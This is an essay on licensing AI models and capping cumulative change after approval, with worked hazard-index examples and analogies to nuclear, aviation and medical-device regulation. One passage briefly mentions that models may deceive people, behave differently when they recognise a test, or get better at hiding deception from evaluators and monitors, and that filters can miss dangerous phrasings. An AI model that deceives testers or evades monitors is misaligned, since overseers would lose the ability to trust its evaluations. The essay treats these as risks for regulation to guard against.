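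Evidence that a model is dangerous usually applies to its more capable successors too. If an earlier model gave serious help with a biological weapon, the authority can presume that a more capable successor will do the same, and put it in the same tier without another trial. The developer could still present evidence that the new model lacks the ability, perhaps because its training data was filtered. But a finding that the earlier model was harmless is weak evidence that a more capable one is. OpenAI treats a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound on what that model can do, and the test is an even weaker guide to what the next model can do. None of OpenAI's earlier models had been designated Critical for cybersecurity, so their results couldn't have shown that Astra belonged in that category, and evaluators had to test Astra itself.

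A finding that one model is harmless can reasonably be applied to another only if the other is no more capable, such as a smaller model from the same family. Even then, the developer should run short tests for specific dangerous abilities, because fine-tuning can improve a model's ability in one subject while leaving its general scores almost unchanged.

A developer can reuse safeguards outside the model, such as filters, with a successor, but their success rate may not carry over. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or stress tests beyond those already in place. However, a new model may phrase dangerous answers in ways a filter misses, or act through tools the filter doesn't monitor. Attackers have also had more time to study the filter. Outside testers should therefore try to defeat the whole system again with the new model inside it. If the successor has entered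 a higher tier, the old safeguards may be too weak even if they still work as designed. OpenAI said that Astra required stronger safeguards, and Constantin put the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%.

The developer has to gather new evidence about the model's behaviour for each release, including how often it refuses dangerous requests, whether it deceives people, whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test, and whether its written reasoning still helps a monitor catch misbehaviour. Further training can change any of these without raising any ability score. Automated refusal tests are cheap, as calculated earlier for fine-tunes, so developers should run them even when releases are frequent. Tests for deception take longer, because a low rate of observed deception could mean that the model is honest or that it has become better at hiding its deception.

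## Limiting cumulative change after a licence is granted

A licence covers a model as the authority reviewed it, plus some later change. The rules for fine-tunes and successors determine which individual changes need a review. The authority also has to limit how much the model can change in total, and it has at least six ways to do so.

| Control | What it stops | What it costs | What it misses |
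|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the last fully reviewed version | A series of small rises | Frequent full reviews if the model improves quickly | A small rise that happens to cross a tier threshold |
| Budget for total change since the licence | Slow movement across several reviews | A new application even if every review went well | Dangers that nobody measures |
| Licence that expires | Reliance on out-of-date evidence | Work on models that haven't changed | Anything that happens between renewals |
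| Public register of each model's ancestry | Lost records | Paperwork, and some disclosure to competitors | False or missing entries |
| Outside checks on the developer's change decisions | Convenient findings that a change is minor | Inspectors who can see company records | Wrong decisions that nobody samples |
| Re-examination of descendants | Reliance on a model that proved dangerous | A wave of reviews after a withdrawal | Copies that nobody registered |

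Nuclear plants, aircraft and medical devices already have versions of some of these controls.

### A worked licence

In this invented example, an authority scores models on a hazard index, where a higher score means the model can help more with serious harm. It licenses a model that scores 60. The next tier starts above 80, and a rise of more than 5 points triggers a full review before release. Each month, the developer releases an update that adds 4 points.

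| Release | Score | Rise since the last release | Rise since the last full review | Review under the second comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed model | 60 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 64 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 68 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 3 | 72 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 4 | 76 | 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 80 | 4 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 84 | 4 | 8 | Yes |

If the authority compares each update with the last release, it never holds a review, and the sixth release reaches 84 under a lower-tier licence. Comparing each update with the last fully reviewed version instead triggers reviews at 68, 76 and 84. The review at 84 comes before release, so the authority can require the higher tier's safeguards first.

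A yearly review alone would find the crossing six months late, when the model had reached 108. To be sure of catching it in time, the authority would need a review at least every

(80 − 60) ÷ 4 = 5 months

and it would have to guess the rate of improvement in advance.

Comparing each release with the last fully reviewed version caught this crossing partly by luck. If each release added exactly 5 points, full reviews would happen at 70 and 80. The next release, at 85, would enter the higher tier without a review, because it would be only 5 points above the last reviewed version and the trigger is a rise of more than 5. The licence therefore also needs an absolute trigger that requires a full review of any release above 80, however small its latest rise.

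A budget is stricter because passing a review doesn't reset it. If the licence allowed a total rise of 15 points from the original 60, the fourth release, at 76, would exceed it, and the developer would have to apply for a new licence two months before the model reached the next tier. The authority should keep a separate budget for each dangerous ability, so that a lower score in chemistry can't offset a higher score in biology.

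Now suppose that any test score can be up to 3 points too high or too low. A model whose true score is just above 80 might score just above 77. The absolute trigger should therefore move down to

80 − 3 = 77

This triggers a review for every model whose true score is above 80, and for some whose true score is lower, since a model with a true score of 75 could measure 78. The fifth release, at 80, would almost certainly get a review too.

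The trigger for a rise is harder to correct because it depends on two scores, and both may be wrong. If the reference score was 3 points too high and the new score is 3 points too low, a real rise of 5 looks like a fall of 1. To catch every real rise of more than 5, the trigger would have to be

5 − 3 − 3 = −1

which would send nearly every release to a full review. If the full review measured the reference version so thoroughly that its error was negligible, the trigger would only need to fall from 5 to 2. But most releases that really added 4 points would still exceed it.

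An authority that couldn't carry out so many reviews might leave this trigger at 5. With an accurate reference score, a real rise of up to 8 points could then go unreviewed, but the absolute trigger at 77 would still catch any crossing into the next tier. Better tests would help more than either adjustment. The authority should also count every run of a test, or the developer could repeat it until the model scored below 77.

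### Nuclear plants and the shrinking allowance

American nuclear plants run for decades, and their operators keep changing them. The rule for these changes is section 50.59, set out in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, part of the government's online code of regulations. An operator can make a change without approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) unless it would alter the technical specifications in the licence or meet any one of eight tests. The tests cover:

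- more than a minimal increase in how often an accident happens, or in how likely important safety equipment is to malfunction;
- more than a minimal increase in the radiation dose that would result from either;
- a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result;
- a design limit that the change would exceed or alter, for a barrier that holds in radioactive material;
- a departure from the method used in the plant's safety analysis.

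An improvement on one test can't make up for failing another. The test about methods matters especially for AI, because without a similar rule a developer could gain room for more change by switching to a more favourable benchmark.

The NRC explained the current wording in the Federal Register (1999). Under the previous rule, operators needed approval for a change if the probability of an accident "may be increased" at all, which the NRC thought had burdened the industry without clear safety benefits. Under the current rule, operators compare each change with the plant as it now stands, not as the NRC first licensed it.

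Comparison with the latest version let medical devices drift. The nuclear rule limits that drift by shrinking the allowance as a plant nears a legal limit:

largest rise in dose without approval = 10% × (legal limit − current calculated dose)

For one kind of accident, the limit is a radiation dose of 300 rem to the thyroid of someone at the edge of the site. If the current calculation gives 25 rem, the operator can add up to 27.5 rem. If an accident would expose control-room staff to 4 rem, against a limit of 5, the operator can add only 0.1 rem. For some accidents, the NRC also has a guideline value well below the legal limit, such as 75 rem for an accident while handling fuel, and the allowance generally stops at that value.

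The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Final Rule* (1999), supported the change but told the NRC that it hadn't properly justified the figure of 10%. One member, Graham Wallis, pointed out that a succession of such reductions "eventually effectively reduces that margin to zero". After n changes that each use the full allowance, the share of the margin left is

0.9^n

Seven changes use up just over half of the margin, and 22 use up 90%. Other members thought the guideline values gave enough protection, or that the worry about 10% was exaggerated.

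The shrinking allowance is still much better than a chain of comparisons with no limit, because the dose can approach the legal maximum but never pass it without approval. Wallis's stronger point was that regulators set margins because their predictions are uncertain, so using up a margin makes sense only if the uncertainty has fallen. On the invented hazard index, a developer shouldn't be able to climb to 79.9 in small steps when the test can be wrong by 3 points.

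The tests for the likelihood of accidents and malfunctions have no such formula. The NRC accepted industry guidance that an operator needn't count an increase if it is too small or too uncertain to detect. Twenty such increases could each pass, although their total might be easy to detect.

An AI licence could also reduce the permitted increase as a model approaches a threshold. A limit of ten per cent of the remaining margin would be too strict for the invented licence, because it would allow a rise of only 2 points at 60, and every monthly release would need approval. A limit of a quarter of the margin would allow 5 points at 60 but only 1 at 76. The authority would still measure the increase from the last fully reviewed version.

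The NRC now wants to loosen section 50.59. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a July 2026 proposal that would let operators show that an increase in risk is minimal by using estimates of the chance of severe accidents, such as damage to the reactor core. Operators could also change some methods of analysis without approval if they followed an NRC-approved programme for checking their models. That is reasonable when a new method is more accurate, but it weakens the protection against operators choosing a method because its results suit them.

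The NRC's chairman hoped to have a final version of the changes to section 50.59 before the commission around the end of the year. In *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, gHale (2026) reported on 28 October that a different rule was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the president's order to speed up licensing, so the section 50.59 changes were still pending then.

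### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An aircraft design needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A manufacturer that changes the design can often amend the existing certificate instead of applying for a new one. In 2000, the FAA issued a rule, *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products*, because fewer designs were completely new and more products were old designs with many changes. In a 2013 notice with the same title, the FAA said that incremental changes had added up to significant differences from the original products.

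*Designation of applicable regulations* (eCFR, section 21.101) requires the changed parts of an aircraft, and anything they affect, to meet the safety standards in force when the manufacturer applies to make the change. The main exception lets the manufacturer use older standards if the FAA finds that the change isn't significant. The FAA considers all previous relevant design changes when it makes this finding. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer keeps its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification no longer hold.

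On paper, this rule is stronger than the one for medical devices. The regulator judges whether a change is significant, taking earlier changes into account, and newer standards normally apply if it is.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the limits of approving changes as amendments to an existing certificate. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the MAX under an amendment to the same certificate. The MAX had larger engines mounted further forward, which affected its handling, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA engineers didn't know about the increase. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each aircraft set off MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing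 346 people.

A new certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because MCAS was new and needed approval either way, and the FAA could have made the same mistakes. But as with DePuy's hip, the danger came from how the parts worked together, and a full investigation would have given the FAA more reason to question how the new software worked with the rest of an old design and how quickly pilots would react when it went wrong.

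In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who do certification work on its behalf. One section of the Act dealt with changed products, and in 2024 the FAA set up a committee, made up largely of industry representatives, to recommend how to implement it. The committee's tasks included writing guidance on assessing changes at the level of the whole aircraft.

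International regulators had proposed that the FAA measure accumulated change from a fixed version of an aircraft, called a "reference type design", when deciding whether to require a new certificate. The Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee (2024) generally opposed using any reference other than the current baseline product. It also opposed relying on a single number, such as thrust or weight, and preferred to combine several criteria, because a large increase in one number may require little new investigation. It noted that the thrust of one Piper Cub model rose by 188% under the same certificate, and that the weight and thrust of Airbus's single-aisle aircraft rose by about 30% with no change to the airframe or systems except a longer fuselage.

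The hazard index can't describe an AI model by itself, just as no single number can describe an aircraft. That is a reason to measure several things against a fixed reference. The committee's examples also show how much a product can change under one certificate.

The committee's *Addendum to Final Report* (2026) sets out how the FAA should use reference designs if it adopts them. A certificate could have several, but the FAA would accept a new one only if the manufacturer had shown that the whole aircraft met a single edition of the safety standards, with no part allowed to meet an older edition instead. An AI licence should have a similar condition, so that only a full review of the model can reset the total of cumulative changes.

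The committee also wanted an exception for projects that run late. In one of its examples, a manufacturer applies in February 2023 and the target date for certification slips to December 2029. The changed parts have to meet newer standards, but the rest of the reference design can stay under the 2023 edition. The FAA would then measure future changes from a design based partly on standards almost seven years old. An AI model's reference evidence would be badly out of date long before seven years had passed.

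All this was still only advice in July 2026, more than five years after the Act. eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, whose wording hasn't changed since 2000, requires a manufacturer to get a new certificate if a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate compliance almost from scratch. It refers to "the proposed change" and doesn't mention earlier changes.

### Approving software changes in advance

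The FDA takes a different approach to medical software. Its proposal to approve updates in advance became the predetermined change control plan, which covers only a limited set of changes that the company describes when it first applies.

The plans respond to a real problem. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, examined 416 AI medical devices and found that 101 had at least one reported update, but only six had one that retrained the model on new data. Companies more often added features, and 55 devices gained a new prediction task. One explanation is that each change could require a new submission, so companies preferred changes that would help sales. The paper also mentions the cost of data and computing. It counted only updates in public clearance records, so it would have missed any retraining that a company approved internally with a letter to file.

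Wu and colleagues also tested retraining by training models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one of three hospitals, then retraining each model on 5,000 cases from another. They scored the models on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Retraining raised scores at the new hospital by an average of 0.075 but lowered them at the original hospital by an average of 0.176. In the worst case, one model's score at its original hospital fell from 0.878 to 0.610.

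A company might have approved all of these updates if it had tested them only at the new hospital. A change plan should therefore specify the tests in advance and include tests on the original patients. (Mixing old cases into the new training data would probably have reduced the losses.) The plan should also limit total change, or a company could follow the plan exactly and still end up with a very different product.

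When Congress put these plans into law in December 2022, it included a good protection against chains. Only the version the agency cleared, before any changes made under the plan, can serve as a predicate for another device.

Advance approval suits narrow changes to an AI model, such as a faster way of running it or an update to a filter's list of blocked terms. It suits further training less well because, as Pacchiardi and colleagues warned, its effects are hard to limit in advance. A plan could still allow such training if the developer tested the result before release and the usual triggers applied.

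### When a licence should expire

If only a new release triggers a review, an unchanged model is never reviewed again, even though attackers keep learning how to defeat its safeguards. An expiry date on the licence makes the authority reassess the model.

A licence's expiry date should depend on how quickly the evidence behind it goes out of date. Nuclear licences are a poor model for this. According to the NRC, Congress chose the original 40-year term for antitrust and financial reasons, not safety. A July 2026 proposal would raise the maximum renewal from 20 years to 40, because the NRC thinks operators are finding and fixing the effects of ageing in time.

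The proposal has a better idea for early site permits, which settle most questions about a location before anyone applies to build a reactor there. These permits now last up to 20 years. Power Magazine reports that the NRC would let them continue indefinitely, but would treat time-sensitive safety and environmental findings as settled for only 20 years unless the holder updated them.

An AI licence could use the same method with much shorter periods. The authority might treat a security inspection as valid for a year and tests of the model's refusals as valid for three months. Developers would then renew only the evidence that had expired, which costs less than repeating a full review. If the authority was late with a renewal, the developer could keep the current version in use for a short time but not release a new one.

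Applications should expire too, or a developer could apply early to avoid a stricter threshold. Under section 21.101, an application to change a large passenger aircraft lasts five years. If the manufacturer hasn't obtained approval by then, it generally has to meet newer standards.

Expiry, like withdrawal, does much less once the developer has published the weights.

### Checking the developer's own decisions

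Even a good trigger works only if someone applies it honestly. Like device manufacturers, nuclear operators judge their own changes and record their reasons, but they must also send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. The FAA decides whether a change to an aircraft is significant, but this protects nobody if the regulator's staff don't have the facts, as happened with the MAX.

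The nuclear arrangement is probably the most practical for AI, but 24 months between reports is far too long. The model in the worked example would have gone from 60 to 156 before the first report. Since the developer already has the test results, it could send them to the authority with every release.

Inspectors could then check a random sample. Suppose a developer decides that 50 changes a year don't need review, and five of those decisions are wrong. If inspectors examine ten at random, the chance that they find at least one wrong decision is

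1 − (45 × 44 × … × 36) ÷ (50 × 49 × … × 41) ≈ 69%

With 20 checks, the chance of finding at least one wrong decision rises to about 93%. When inspectors find one, they should search more widely, and if it was deliberate, the developer should pay a penalty larger than the cost of the review it avoided. Inspectors should also choose some cases themselves, since a random sample could easily miss the most dangerous change of the year.

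Inspectors need the models as well as the paperwork, so that they can rerun the same test on the old and new versions instead of relying on a score recorded a year earlier. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about one terabyte at two bytes per weight, so the developer could store every fully reviewed version quite cheaply.

### Ancestry records and withdrawn models

A public register would show which models each licensed model came from, including any model that generated its training examples. It should also show the date of the last full review and which evidence the developer carried over from an earlier licence. The authority could keep the details of dangerous tests confidential.

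The register has to be complete from the start because one missing document can break every chain that passes through it. Robles found predicate information for about 99% of the orthopaedic devices cleared in 2020, but only 79% had a complete record through two links, 34% through three and 9% through four. A simple remedy is to refuse a licence until the developer has registered all the model's direct ancestors.

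The authority also has to decide when two copies count as the same model. Ferrario argues that the EU AI Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at once are the same, and largely leaves the question to other rules. In the hospital triage example, the provider has licensed the system to 12 institutions, and each could end up with a different version if its engineers made changes. A digital fingerprint would show whether two copies had the same weights. The register would need to record tools and safeguards separately, because the same weights can be much more dangerous with different tools.

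Accurate records let the authority act on a model's descendants when it withdraws that model's licence. After ProteGen was recalled, nobody had to re-examine the surgical meshes descended from it. The EU's six-month rule for reference models applies only to the developer that used the comparison.

An authority should first consider why it withdrew the licence. If the company failed to protect its weights from theft, models that other companies built from them may need no new tests. If the model had a hidden dangerous ability, anything built from its weights or trained on its outputs might have it too. A developer that relied on the withdrawn model's test results would need new evidence, even if its own model shared no weights with the withdrawn one.

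Full reviews of every descendant could overwhelm the authority. If each model had three direct descendants, the original would have 39 descendants within three generations (3 + 9 + 27). At 1,200 hours each, the reviews would take 46,800 hours, nearly a fifth of the yearly capacity of the 125 reviewers imagined earlier. It would be better for the authority to run a short test for the specific fault on all 39 within days, pause new releases of any top-tier descendants, and reserve full reviews for models that failed or gave unclear results.

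### Keeping strict limits from blocking safety fixes

A developer that finds a flaw shouldn't have to leave it unfixed for three weeks while the authority reviews the repair. Strict limits could also discourage less urgent improvements. The aviation committee warned that a cut-off based on one number might block design changes that make aircraft safer, and the low rate of retraining among medical devices is consistent with the same problem.

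Some nuclear operators objected in 1999 that making a plant safer could reduce their freedom to change it later without approval. Suppose a plant's calculated dose is 100 rem, the limit is 300 rem, and no lower guideline applies. The operator can raise the dose to 115 rem without approval, because the allowance is 20 rem. If the operator first improves the plant and lowers the dose to 80 rem, the allowance becomes 22 rem, and going to 115 rem now needs approval because it is an increase of 35 rem.

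If a licence compares safeguards with the best version approved so far, a developer might hesitate to try a very strict filter because it could never relax it. The licence could let developers register a new safeguard as a trial for, say, 60 days, and raise the required standard only if they kept the safeguard after the trial. Safeguards the authority already required would stay in force during the trial.

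Urgent repairs need a fast route. If a change only strengthened safeguards, the developer could release it immediately, notify the authority the same day, and submit test results within a week. The authority could reverse the change if the results were bad. Filters, account checks and protection against theft would usually qualify. Retraining the model to refuse more requests is riskier because it changes the weights and could affect other behaviour. The developer should therefore run the short ability and refusal tests before releasing a retrained model.

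Developers would have a strong reason to label ordinary updates as safety fixes. They might combine a better filter with a more capable model, or argue that the filter made up for the added danger. The fast route should therefore exclude any release that also adds tools, widens access or is meant to improve performance. Developers shouldn't get a larger ability budget for adding a stronger safeguard, because someone may later find a way around it.

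Changes made through the fast route have to count toward the same totals as any others, even when the developer labels them honestly. Suppose a developer makes ten changes through this route, and each adds 2 points to the hazard index. Each rise is within the test's error of 3 points, so none would stand out on its own, but together they take the model from 60 to 80. A developer that misuses the route should lose access to it.
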